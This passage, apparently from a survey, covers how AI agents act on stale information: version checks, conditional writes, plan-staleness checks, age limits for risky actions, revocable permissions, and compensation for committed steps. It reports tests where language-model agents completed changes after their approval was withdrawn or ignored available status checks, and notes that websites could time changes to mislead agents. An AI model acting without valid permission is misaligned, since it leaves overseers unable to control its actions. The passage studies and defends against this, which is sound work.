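The agent's version still has the old price, so the colleague's correction disappears. Both saves succeed, and neither the agent nor the colleague gets a warning. If the agent had read the file again at 10:00:39, it would have seen the correction but missed one made half a second later. Rereading shortens the period in which the agent can miss a change, but doesn't eliminate it.

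### Comparing versions before writing

A lock would prevent the problem by reserving the file for the agent from when it reads the file until it writes to it, much as a dispatcher can reserve a van. But a language model may take a long time between the two, and everyone else has to wait. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, tried locks with 20 agents working on the same code. The agents held locks for too long or failed to release them, and together they did only as much work as one to three agents would.

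Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, proposed a way for databases to manage without locks. Anyone may read at any time, but the database checks for conflicts before it accepts a write. Many systems now do this with version numbers. For the price list, it works like this:

1. The agent reads the file, and the software records that it was version 7.
2. The colleague saves the correction, which becomes version 8.
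3. The agent submits its change on the condition that the file is still at version 7.
4. The software finds version 8 and rejects the change.
5. The agent reads version 8, adds the product to it, and submits the change again, this time on the condition that the file is still at version 8.

Checking at the moment of action works well when conflicts are rare. If changes come at random, the chance that an attempt succeeds is e^(−λT), as with the route computation that new orders kept interrupting. Here λ is the average number of changes a minute and T is the number of minutes the agent needs to prepare its own change. With one change a minute and 40 seconds of preparation, the chance is 51%, so the agent needs about two attempts on average. With six changes a minute, the chance is 1.8% and the agent needs about 55 attempts.

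A database can usually repeat a rejected transaction in milliseconds, but an agent whose work is rejected may lose minutes of it. *CoAgent* (2026) therefore proposes telling the agent about the change instead, so that it can decide whether the change matters and redo only the affected steps. But safety then depends on the model's judgement, and models often misjudge what new information means for their task.

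*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, a system that manages a folder of code that several agents edit at once. Before accepting an edit, STORM checks whether any file the agent has read has since changed, not just the one it is changing, because new code may call a function that another agent has renamed. When STORM rejects an edit, it sends the agent the current file and a list of what has changed. It also briefly reserves the file for that agent so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work.

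In one test, agents had to fill in missing code in 16 software projects. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a manager and up to four STORM agents passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests. A single agent passed 66.4%, and a team whose members worked in separate copies and merged them at the end passed 63.8%. With two other models, the single agent did slightly better than STORM on this measure, but STORM passed more tests in total because it did better on large projects. The STORM agents also left comments in the code to explain their edits to each other, so the version checks may not account for all of the improvement.

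Cursor also replaced its locks with version checks, which it found simpler and more robust. But still no agent took on the large, complex tasks.

### Putting the check inside the action

A version check is only safe if the file can't change between the comparison and the write. If the agent's software asks for the version, gets 7, and then sends a separate instruction to write, the colleague can still save a correction in between. A *conditional operation* avoids this by combining the condition and the action in one instruction, such as "write this if the file is still at version 7". The system that holds the file then compares and writes in a single step. A dispatch system can do the same by assigning van A only if its status is still "free".

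Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, measured the difference on a real database. They tested 16 operations that agents might perform on computer systems, such as deleting a file or giving someone access. In most trials, another program changed something just before the write. Half of these changes made the action unsafe, and the rest were harmless.

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes that blocked the action | Actions completed safely |
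|---|---|---|---|
| Write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Write only if the version is the same | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Write only if the action's conditions still hold | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

The separate check caught nothing because the researchers timed each change to fall between the check and the write. When changes came at random times, at most 0.2% of attempts with a separate check were unsafe, compared with 66% of unchecked writes in one busy setting. So a separate check just before acting removes most of the risk in ordinary use, but it offers little protection against deliberately timed changes.

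The last two rows differ because a version number shows that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. Suppose an agent wants to publish a dataset that has passed its quality tests. The version goes from 17 to 18 whether someone adds a note for the auditors or the dataset fails a new test, so a version check blocks publication in both cases. A check of the conditions themselves, such as "the dataset has passed its tests", blocks publication only when the dataset fails the new test.

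But someone has to write down all the conditions. Zheng and colleagues tested five dangers that the conditions did not cover, and the condition check missed all five. The version check caught three, because those changes affected the record the agent was about to modify. It missed the other two because the changes were elsewhere in the database. In one of those two cases, the agent deleted a file that another job had just started to use.

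Adding "if no job is using the file" to the deletion solved this only when the job had already registered its use. It failed in all 100 trials where the job was still registering when the deletion began. Making the job and the deletion lock the same record first fixed the problem and took 0.2 milliseconds longer than the original deletion. A lock this short causes little of the waiting that Cursor saw, because the software doesn't hold it while waiting for a model to respond.

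The software should also record which version the model read, instead of relying on the model to repeat it. Phi-4-mini, a small model from Microsoft, gave the wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals. If it read version 17 but reported 18, and someone then changed the record to version 18, the numbers matched and the unsafe write went ahead. Such unsafe writes occurred in 14.7% of Phi-4-mini's decisions, and in none when the software kept the version.

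The information an agent gets after a rejection affects what it does next. When Zheng and colleagues told four small models only that the version had changed, and showed them a possibly outdated copy of the record, the models tried the unsafe action again 48.2% of the time. When the message named the condition that had failed and gave its current value, they did so 1.6% of the time.

### How large the gap is in working agents

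*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, a survey from July 2026, lists only two papers on this gap in language-model agents. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) studied agents that use tools such as email, calendars and bank accounts. They reviewed 66 tasks that needed at least two tool calls and judged by hand that in 56 of them, one call read something that a later call assumed was unchanged. They then tested three defences with GPT-4o.

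| Defence | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the request | Tells the agent to check immediately before acting, or to act in one step | Plans with a gap fell from 55 to 53 |
| Monitoring the plan | Looks for pairs of tool calls that could leave a gap | Found 14% of the gaps in the agent's plans |
| Fusing tools | Runs both calls as one tool | Average gap fell from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds |

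With all three defences, the share of runs that contained a vulnerable sequence fell from 12% to 8%, a drop of about three tasks. The monitor did badly partly because it had information only about what each tool did, not about what the user had asked for. Fusing tools clearly shortened the gap between calls, but it also meant the model couldn't use the result of the first call to decide whether to make the second. That is fine for looking up an address and sending a standard message to it, but not for reading a contract and deciding whether to sign.

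The study counted opportunities for error, not how often something actually changed at the wrong moment. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, made the changes happen. They gave ten open-source browser agents 14 tasks, nine on test pages and five on real websites, where the page changed while the agent was deciding what to do. The changes were of three kinds:

- the layout changed, for example when a subscription pop-up covered the button the agent was about to click
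- the data changed, for example when a ticket rose from $500 to $700 and the user had set a limit of $600
- something expired, such as a one-time password

All ten agents failed every task in which data changed or something expired. Three handled all the layout changes because they selected buttons by their identity in the page's code. The other seven clicked a screen position, so they hit whatever had moved there. One of these seven, Midscene, could read the page's code but still clicked by position.

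A warning in the agent's instructions to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. Jiang and colleagues then added software that records changes to the page while the model is thinking. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record, and if anything relevant has changed, it cancels the action and alerts the user. They tested it on one of the agents, running each task ten times, and it prevented every failure.

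The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step and cut the gap from about 10 seconds to 0.13. If a page changes at random once a minute on average, the chance that it changes during the gap falls from 15% to 0.2%. A hostile website could time its changes to mislead an agent, but this is much harder when the gap is short and comes at an unpredictable moment.

However, the test measured only whether the agent did the wrong thing, so an agent that stopped at every change would get a perfect score. Many websites constantly replace advertisements, so users might get many needless alerts. Jiang and colleagues did not report how many tasks the agent still finished. They suggest that browsers should let an agent submit an action together with a condition, such as "click this button if it is still in the same place". This would be a conditional operation, which leaves no gap between the check and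 the action.

An agent with a multi-step plan also needs a rule for what to do with the remaining steps when one fails its check. *Before Acting, Change the State* (Yang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) describes Veer, a system that finds each step's target again on the live page, carries out the step, and compares the result with the expected one. If they differ, Veer drops all the remaining steps and makes a new plan, because those steps may depend on something that never happened.

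### When the facts are fresh but the plan is old

These checks compare what an agent has read with what is true now, but they can miss a problem when one agent makes a decision and another carries it out. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) gives an example in which an agent read a ticket and passed its decision to another agent before the ticket changed. The first agent had not written anything, so the software never checked whether the ticket it had read was still current. This happened in about 3% of sessions. The 1981 method covered such cases in databases by treating the result of a query like a write, so the database had to validate it too.

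An outdated plan is harder to notice when the agent carrying it out has up-to-date information. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of a customer order. A planning agent reads version 3 of the customer's requirements and writes a plan to ship the goods. The customer then cancels, which creates version 4. A second agent retrieves the latest requirements and the latest plan, and ships the goods anyway. Although the plan is the latest one, it is based on requirements that no longer apply.

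Chen and colleagues first ran 30 workflows without any checks to see whether this happens in practice. In 25 of them, the agent that had to act had both the new requirements and a plan based on the old ones. It took the right action in 10 of those cases and the wrong one in 15.

To catch stale plans, PlanFence compares three versions of the requirements just before an important action: the one the plan was based on, the one the agent now has, and the one the requirements' owner has.

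| Plan used | Agent holds | Owner has | What PlanFence does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 | Lets the action go ahead |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | Asks for a new plan |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4, then asks for a new plan |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | Fetches version 4, then asks for a new plan |

Checking only whether the agent's information is current would let the cancelled order in the second row through. In the last row the plan is up to date, so PlanFence is stricter than necessary. PlanFence allows one new plan, then compares the versions again. If they still don't match, it blocks the action.

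The software stores links with each plan that identify the exact records the planner received. PlanFence follows these links to find out which version of the requirements the plan used. If the plan was based on a review, and the review on the requirements, PlanFence traces the links through the review to the requirements. It blocks the action if a record is missing or if two links lead to different versions of the requirements. Fetching newer requirements doesn't alter these links, so it cannot make an old plan look current.

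### Testing PlanFence

Chen and colleagues showed how much these links matter using S-Bus, an existing version checker that tracks what each agent reads. S-Bus caught a change to the requirements in all 30 trials when the same session made and carried out the plan, but in none when a different agent took over, because the new agent had read only the new requirements. When the researchers supplied the version of the requirements the plan had used, S-Bus caught the change in all 30 trials again. PlanFence recovered that version from the links and caught the change in 29 trials. The other trial failed because the software timed out while starting.

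PlanFence was also tested in 30 live workflows. In each, five agents running the same open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, handled a reservation, an order or a software release, and the requirements changed once after planning. PlanFence completed all 30, as did a system that kept the same links in a single shared store. A system that only kept the agents' information up to date acted on the old plan all 30 times.

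That last result understates the value of fresh information, because the system fetched the new requirements only after the agent had chosen its action. In a later test, the agent got them before choosing and took the right action in 28 of 30 workflows, but none of the workflows succeeded. Another agent, which reviewed the result, still had the old requirements and made a wrong correction after the right action. PlanFence avoided this by passing the checked requirements on to the reviewer. The researchers did not test a system that refreshed every agent's information before it acted, which might have done as well as PlanFence when the requirements changed only once.

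### Announcing changes or checking before each action

To make the comparison, an agent needs to know the current version. The owner can announce every change to all the other agents, or each agent can ask the owner when it is ready to act. Let ρ be the number of changes per action, N the number of agents, and a the cost of sending one announcement. For each action, announcing costs

ρ × (N − 1) × a

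If an agent asks about d records, at a cost of q for each question and answer, and does so r times, checking costs

r × d × q

With five agents, the owner of a record sends four announcements for every change. Suppose each announcement counts as one message and a question with its answer counts as two. An agent that asks about one record before replanning and again afterwards then also uses four messages, so the two methods are equal when there is one change per action. If changes are rarer, announcing takes fewer messages, because many checks find nothing new. If changes are more frequent, checking takes fewer, because the owner announces several versions that nobody will use, since only the latest matters when the agent acts.

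Chen and colleagues measured both methods with recorded decisions, using delays from a real mobile phone network.

| Changes per action | Delay per action, announcing | Delay per action, checking | Data sent per action, announcing | Data sent per action, checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 ms | 143 ms | 5.8 KiB | 5.8 KiB |
| 1 | 187 ms | 237 ms | 11.6 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
| 4 | 403 ms | 231 ms | 23.5 KiB | 8.1 KiB |
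| 16 | 1,196 ms | 227 ms | 65.8 KiB | 8.1 KiB |

Announcing was faster at up to one change per action, and checking was faster at four or more. A model call took about 600 ms in the live workflows, so the choice makes little difference when changes are rare. At 16 changes per action, announcing added a delay about as long as two model calls.

Sending announcements in batches is faster but unsafe. With one change per action, sending them once every 16 steps of work cut the delay from 187 to 37 ms, but only 30 of 630 actions were then based on current requirements.

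Checking also takes longer when an action depends on many records. PlanFence was faster than requesting the versions of all eight shared records when an action depended on only one of them, but it had no advantage when the action depended on all eight.

### What PlanFence can miss

PlanFence checks only the records that a developer has declared relevant. If the plan to ship an order also depends on an undeclared stock level, the goods may sell out without PlanFence detecting it. Declaring every record the planner received would be safer, but it would cause more unnecessary replanning. A plan can also be wrong even when all its information is current. In a test where nothing changed, two of the 30 recorded decisions were mistaken.

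Frequent changes can also stop an agent from acting at all. Chen and colleagues allowed the agent one new plan and let the requirements keep changing while the agent made it. Their results were close to e^(−λT), the version-check formula for the chance that nothing changes in that time.

| Time to make the new plan | Changes per second | Chance of no change | Actions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
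| 1 s | 0.25 | 78% | 22 of 30 |
| 1 s | 1 | 37% | 9 of 30 |
| 1 s | 2 | 14% | 4 of 30 |
| 2 s | 0.25 | 61% | 16 of 30 |
| 2 s | 1 | 14% | 4 of 30 |
| 2 s | 2 | 2% | 0 of 30 |

Two of the missing actions didn't happen because software failed to start, and PlanFence blocked the rest. When only unrelated records changed, all 30 actions went ahead, even with two changes a second and an agent that took two seconds to plan. Allowing more attempts would help at the lower rates, but at two changes a second, an agent that takes two seconds to plan would need about 55 attempts.

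PlanFence also leaves a small gap between its last check and the action. In these tests, one of the 252 actions that passed the check was out of date when it took effect, because the requirements had changed about 9 ms after the owner's last answer. Chen and colleagues point out that closing this gap takes extra coordination between the check and the action. If the shipping system also held the requirements, it could ship the order only if they were still at version 4, and could check in the same step whether the agent still had permission. This is much harder when the customer's requirements, the stock level and the permission belong to different systems, because any one of them can change while the others are being checked.

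## Limiting actions by the age of information and the cost of error

An agent cannot always check the facts at the moment it acts. A river gauge may be offline, or a customer may not answer the phone. The agent needs a rule for what it may do with the information it has. An hour-old reading might be good enough for sending a drone but not for sending a boat with people on board.

### The basic rule

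Suppose a rescue boat can take a fast route under a bridge or a safe detour. The detour always costs C. The fast route costs nothing extra if the river is below the limit, but if it is above, the boat is lost, at a cost of L. If the chance that the river is above the limit is p, the fast route has an expected loss of p × L. The dispatcher should therefore take it only while

p × L < C, which means p < C / L

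The highest acceptable risk is 10% if the loss is ten times the cost of the detour, and 1% if the loss is a hundred times the cost.

Since the risk grows with the age of the reading, setting a maximum acceptable risk also sets a maximum age. That age is d²/(σ²z²), the same formula as the deadline to look again. For the same river, last seen 20 cm below the limit, d²/σ² is four hours. For a 10% risk, z is 1.28, so the reading may be up to 4/1.28² = 2.4 hours old. For a 1% risk, the maximum age is 0.74 hours, as before.

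| Loss compared with the detour | Highest acceptable risk | Age limit, river 20 cm below | Age limit, river 10 cm below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 20% | 5.6 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 10 times | 10% | 2.4 hours | 37 minutes |
| 100 times | 1% | 44 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 times | 0.1% | 25 minutes | 6 minutes |

These limits apply to the moment of action. If the water has to stay below the limit for the whole trip, 2.4 hours drops to 1.5 hours.

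These limits also assume a river that changes gradually. Facts that change in a single jump need shorter limits. If restaurant tables stay free for two hours on average, information that a table is free can be at most 13 minutes old for a 10% risk that the table has been taken, 72 seconds for 1% and 7 seconds for 0.1%.

The age limit is the point at which the two routes are equally good, which is a low standard. If the boat is worth 1,000 units and the detour costs 100, a drone flight costing 30 is already worthwhile when the reading is 1.2 hours old, half the age limit. A dispatcher who can look again should usually do so well before the limit.

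### What the rule needs

The probabilities have to be calibrated, which means that about 10% of cases with an estimated risk of 10% should go wrong. If the river is twice as volatile as the dispatcher believes, the real risk at the 2.4-hour limit is 26% instead of 10%. At the 44-minute limit, which applies when the stakes are high, it is 12% instead of 1%. The same mistake therefore multiplies the risk by about 12 at the shorter limit, compared with 2.6 at the longer one.

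Risk estimates can be accurate overall but wrong for the actions that software approves, because software that approves only low-risk actions tends to pick cases where it has underestimated the risk. Chang checked for this in the simulated floods by dividing the irreversible actions that the software had approved into 12 groups. The estimates were off by more than five percentage points in three groups, and an error of six points was possible even in the best group.

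Someone also has to estimate the loss. For a gradually changing river, a rough estimate is enough, since a tenfold error only moves the age limit from 44 minutes to 25. Who makes the estimate matters more, because a company that counts only the price of the boat will accept older readings than its passengers would.

Finally, the rule compares the risky action with a safe one, so it doesn't apply if the detour has flooded too. In that case, Chang's software passes the decision to a human commander.

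### A gate for rescue boats

Chang's simulator, Flood-SAR, implements such a rule as a gate, a fixed program that checks each proposed action before it goes ahead. The gate evaluates practical claims instead of single measurements. For example, the claim "boat B2 can reach this group of people" holds only if the boat has enough fuel, the channel is open and the water is calm enough for that type of boat.

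| What the gate checks | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Age of the observation behind an irreversible action | At most 30 minutes |
| Uncertainty of the prediction | At most 0.30 |
| Support, or how well the evidence covers this situation | At least 0.60 |
| How unusual the conditions are for the model | At most 0.35 |
| How far ahead the prediction reaches | At most 8 steps |
| How long the prediction remains valid | Until the action ends |
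| Evidence against the claim | None left unanswered |
| Authority | Required for sending a rescue boat or ground team |

The gate can block an action, escalate it to the commander, qualify it (allow it only in a limited form), hold it or clear it. It checks these five outcomes in that order and takes the first that applies, so it clears an action only if none of the other four applies.

The gate can qualify reversible probes, such as sending a drone to look at a channel, without the commander's authority, because a mistaken drone flight does little harm. A reading can therefore be too old to justify sending a boat but still good enough to justify sending a drone for a new reading. In one demonstration, the gate held a boat because support was too low, and the software identified the missing observation. A drone made that observation, and the gate then cleared a different route.

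A fixed age limit is not enough, because readings of the same age can carry very different risks. In the river model, acting on a 30-minute-old reading carries a risk of 0.2% if the river was 20 cm below the limit, 8% if it was 10 cm below and 24% if it was 5 cm below. In the repair experiment, Chang used age limits of four and seven minutes and risk limits of 12% and 20%, depending on how serious the consequences were. Under the basic rule, those risk limits are appropriate when the loss from an error is about eight and five times the cost of the safe alternative, respectively.

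The prediction model can also go out of date. In another experiment, Chang replaced the model in the middle of each mission with a version that nobody had yet approved for high-stakes decisions. Without a check on the model's version, the gate cleared 3.7 high-stakes actions per mission that relied on an outdated or unapproved version. Adding the check cut this to zero by holding or escalating the same number of actions. The average number of people rescued fell from 3.45 to 3.28, though this difference could be due to chance.

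Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose similar limits for language-model agents, with more severe actions requiring more confidence. In their example, an agent has to rebook an employee's trip because a meeting has moved. It may act alone only if the flight is domestic, the cabin is the same and the fare is at most $200 higher, and it must use seat information less than 15 minutes old. Even then, it may reserve a fare but not buy the ticket. They have not tested the idea on a working system.

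### Actions that suit either state

Sometimes an agent can choose an action that works whichever state the world is in. Suppose the boat can go up to the bridge, look at the water and turn back if it is too high. Turning back adds 50 units to the 100 for the detour, for a total of 150 if the river is above the limit. If it isn't, the plan adds nothing.

| Age of the reading | Risk | Fast route | Detour | Go to the bridge and look |
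|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2.3% | 23 | 100 | 3 |
| 4 hours | 15.9% | 159 | 100 | 24 |
| 16 hours | 30.9% | 309 | 100 | 46 |

Going to look has the lowest expected loss however old the reading is, so the dispatcher hardly needs to know the reading's age. However, going to look requires a safe place to turn round.

A dispatcher can also hedge by sending more vehicles than an incident needs. *Dispatching Fire Trucks under Stochastic Driving Times* (Usanov, van de Ven and van der Mei, 2019) describes how the Amsterdam fire department sends two trucks from different stations to small fires in the city centre, even though one is enough. The streets are narrow, and a truck stuck behind a garbage truck has to back out and find another way. The first truck to arrive stays, and the other returns to its station.

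This works best if the trucks take different routes. Suppose each has a 10% chance of arriving late. If their delays are independent, both will be late only 1% of the time. But if half of that risk comes from a street on both routes, both will be late about 5% of the time.

The second truck also can't respond to other fires while it is out. Usanov and colleagues calculated which pairs of trucks to send, allowing for shared streets and future fires. In their model, this cut late arrivals by about 20% on average compared with sending the two closest trucks. Ignoring the shared streets made the results more than 20% worse in some cases. They also describe an older study of fires whose severity was unknown, from a research project on New York's fire department. It found that dispatchers should send two trucks instead of one only when enough trucks are free.

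### Permission goes stale too

An agent's permission to act can also change after the agent last checked it. Suppose a user lets an agent spend up to $600 on a flight to a conference, and the payment authorisation lasts until midnight. If the organisers cancel the conference at noon, the payment will still go through, even though the user no longer needs the flight.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, calls this "ghost execution" and argues that a permission should end when its justification does. An expiry time is a useful backstop because it limits how long an outdated permission can do harm. Letting users withdraw permission is not enough, since a user may become unable to do so.

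*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them dynamically or let them expire with age. *Lingering Authority* (2026) describes an approach for coding agents that ties each temporary permission to part of a task. An agent that needs a second file to complete a change gets access to it only for that step.

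In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested whether agents notice when they lose permission. Five models worked on 18 tasks that involved lasting changes to a service. Their instructions allowed a change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed something it depended on. Depending on the test condition, the agents received no signal, had a tool for checking the status, or got a notice. The table shows how often they completed the task without valid permission.

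| Model | No signal | Status tool available | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 10 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 17 of 27 | 0 of 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 0 of 36 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's safety filter blocked some requests. The three strongest models almost always obeyed a notice, but only GPT-5.6 regularly used the status tool. It checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs, compared with 12 for Sonnet. The first column is partly unfair to the agents because they had no way to see some of the changes. But even when their ordinary tools could have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 went ahead in 8 of 14 cases and Sonnet in 9.

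Ordinary tests can miss when an agent acts after its permission has been withdrawn. Santos-Grueiro modified three tasks from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, by adding a permission that could be withdrawn. In all three tasks, four of the models made the change after losing permission. The official scoring still gave them full marks because it compares only the final state of the database.

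Software can avoid acting on an outdated permission by checking it as part of the action itself, as with a conditional write to a file. The check has to find a single approval that passes every test. Suppose a manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of a support ticket. The ticket changes to version 8, and the manager gives approval 4 for the new version, then withdraws approval 4. Approval 3 is still active. Software that looks separately for an active approval and for an approval that matches the current version will find both, although no active approval covers version 8.

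Checking that an approval is still valid is harder when one service holds the approvals and another makes the change. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a single-use pass that expires quickly. If a pass lasts ten seconds and the owner withdraws the approval after two, the agent can still use the pass during the remaining eight. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) discusses tool calls that are already on their way when their permission ends, which the receiving system may have to check again.

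Agents also do better after a refusal if they have a safe alternative. In one test, coding agents fixed a bug and then had to publish the result, but the owner had withdrawn permission to publish to the live version without notice. Their instructions named a test version as a fallback, which had its own permission. When the software checked permissions, the three strongest models published to the test version in 11 of 12 runs and stopped in the remaining run. When it checked only that the code was current, they published to the live version without permission in all 12.

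### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, in southern Iran, killed at least 120 children. Press reports attribute the strike to the United States, which had not admitted responsibility by mid-October (DeCamp 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*).

凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, cites US officials on the causes of a US strike on an Iranian primary school. Pentagon investigators reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated images and over-reliance on AI. By this account, the military had identified the site as a military facility years earlier. By 2018, commercial satellite images showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. Intelligence analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected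 to the main military intelligence database.

The officials also said that some staff at US Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, a battlefield intelligence platform made by Palantir. Some expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent information about targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

If this account is right, the information was at least seven years out of date, and the action was irreversible. Any reasonable age limit would have required someone to look at the site again first. But such a limit works only if the database records when someone last observed the site, not just when someone last edited the entry. Someone must also be responsible for checking. Some of the staff apparently left that to the software, while its maker says it was not the software's job. "Over-reliance on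 AI" may therefore refer to people skipping a check, not to an error by the software itself. The analysts' warning may also never have reached the people who chose the target.

No official findings are available to settle this. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) reported that military leaders had not yet ordered the usual intelligence review. Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported demands in Congress that month for the Pentagon to publish its findings. In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold them until after the midterm elections, according to a Bloomberg report that DeCamp cites.

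### The costs of holding

Holding a boat also does harm, because people go on waiting in the flood. The basic rule can account for this harm by including it in C, the cost of the safe alternative. Suppose the detour is closed, and waiting for a new reading would do 300 units of harm. If losing the boat would do 1,000 units, the highest acceptable risk rises from 10% to 30%, and the age limit rises from 2.4 hours to 14.5. If waiting does at least half as much harm as losing the boat, the model has no age limit, because the risk never reaches 50%.

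A gate with fixed thresholds makes no such allowance. In Chang's main comparison, the more cautious refresh rule held more actions and rescued fewer people than a rule that looked every ten minutes. The weights given to different errors probably don't explain this. In 20 earlier missions, Chang tried 144 ways of weighting stale actions, people left behind, withdrawn orders and unnecessary holds, and a cautious rule never did better than the ten-minute one.

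Holding an action does less harm if it also prompts a check for new evidence. In one of Chang's experiments, the software automatically requested new evidence when an irreversible action required it. When Chang switched off these requests but kept the gate's requirement for fresh evidence, the share of proposed irreversible actions that went ahead fell from 24% to 12%, and the completion rate fell from 44% to 38%.

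Bucci and colleagues accept that a system should sometimes continue when it can't check its authority, for example in an emergency or when stopping would do more harm. But they want designers to justify each exception rather than let the system continue by default.

Another objection is that an agent may be overconfident about how fresh its information is. In 40 more simulated missions, Chang examined the first stale action that got past the gate. The software had sent a boat with 97.4% confidence, based on evidence only 12 minutes old. A prediction made with that confidence should be wrong about once in 39 cases, so one mistake does not prove that the software was overconfident. But the software still sent the boat when Chang replayed the decision with no delay in the evidence, and then with a stricter tolerance for errors, so a limit on age cannot catch every mistake.

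Most of the language-model agents that had a status tool often failed to use it. It is therefore safer to have ordinary software calculate each observation's age from its timestamp and apply the limit than to rely on the model's judgement.

People can also become careless if an agent asks them to approve too much. Bucci and colleagues warn that users who get too many requests will grant broad permissions just to stop the interruptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a trade-off in which too many requests lead people to choose "remember my approval", while too few leave outdated permissions in place. Neither work measures how quickly people become careless, but it is easy to see why they would when stale actions are rare. When Chang's software looked every ten minutes, only about one action in 465 was stale. A commander who spent 30 seconds reviewing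 each action would spend almost four hours on reviews for every stale action, and nearly every review would end in approval.

An agent makes fewer requests for approval if it asks only about actions that could do serious harm. Armesto and Kolb suggest that people approve rules instead of individual actions, such as a rule that lets the agent rebook domestic trips for up to $200 more. The person then decides only about the exceptions. But this permission can also go stale. If fares rise sharply, the agent will either ask about almost every trip or need a new limit.

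## Repairing commitments that rested on stale information

Even the strictest checks don't prevent every action based on stale information, because reports take time to arrive. A boat may leave after its route has closed but before the dispatcher hears about the closure. The dispatcher then has to deal with the boat and everything else the software has arranged around it.

Chang proves that repair can't help if an action is irreversible. Whether the action was stale depends on the world at the moment it took effect, and any repair comes later. If a boat can't turn back, an hour-old reading of 20 cm below the limit carries the same 2.3% risk however good the repair system is.

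### What an agent can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of AI agents into five classes.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing | Reading a file |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved copy | Editing a private file |
| Compensable | Another action, at a known cost, with an acceptable result | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
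| Hard to recover | Help from a person or an outside organisation, or unlimited effort | Removing someone's access to an account |
| Irreversible | Recovery is impossible | Sending a secret to a stranger |

People who have read a message may still remember it after it is deleted. Even a reversible action can be hard to undo safely, because other people may have added their own work since. For example, restoring an old price list also removes any correction a colleague has made in the meantime.

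Waghmare and Sufi tested this with four small text files. Restoring the whole file erased the later work every time. A three-way merge, which separates the agent's change from later ones, removed only the agent's change when the other edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file for a person to resolve. In a similar database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its original state, so comparing the two would not have revealed the loss.

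### The saga method

For longer chains of actions, database engineers use a method called a saga. Chang and Geng (2025) credit it to Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) and adapt it to language-model agents in *SagaLLM*. Each step takes effect on its own, so the software doesn't have to lock a flight, a hotel and a hire car until all three are ready. Each step also has a matching compensation, a later action that restores what the step disturbed. If the fourth step fails, the software compensates for the third, then the second, then the first.

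To use a saga when a fact changes, the software also has to record which steps relied on which facts. Suppose it has made these commitments by 10:00:

| Commitment | What it relies on | Compensation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Boat 2 brings people through the channel to the north dock | The channel is open | Stop the boat and free it for a new route |
| 2. The north dock keeps a berth free at 10:40 | Commitment 1 | Release the berth |
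| 3. Ambulance 5 meets the boat there at 10:40 | Commitment 2 | Release the ambulance |
| 4. Ambulance 7 drives to a road accident | A phone call | Release the ambulance |

At 10:15 a drone finds debris blocking the channel. The repair has four steps:

1. Record that the channel is closed.
2. Follow the links from the channel to the boat, from the boat to the berth, and from the berth to ambulance 5. Nothing links the channel to ambulance 7, so it keeps driving.
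3. Compensate in reverse order, by releasing ambulance 5, then the berth, then the boat.
4. Make a new plan, in which the boat takes a detour to the south dock and a berth and an ambulance are ready there at 11:05. These commitments have to pass the same checks as the old ones.

The order matters if something interrupts the repair. If the radio fails after the software has released ambulance 5, the boat still has a berth. If the software starts with the boat instead, the same failure might leave the dock and the ambulance reserved for a boat that isn't coming.

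Compensation doesn't undo everything. Ambulance 5 has driven 15 minutes for nothing and may now be too far from another patient. If the boat has already hit the debris, releasing the berth and the ambulance won't help the people on board.

### Leaving the repair to ordinary software

A language model can lose track of what it has done, or compensate for its actions in the wrong order. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) therefore assigns compensation to a separate program that logs every tool call. If a call fails, the program retries it, then looks for an alternative. If neither works, it compensates for the completed calls, starting with the latest.

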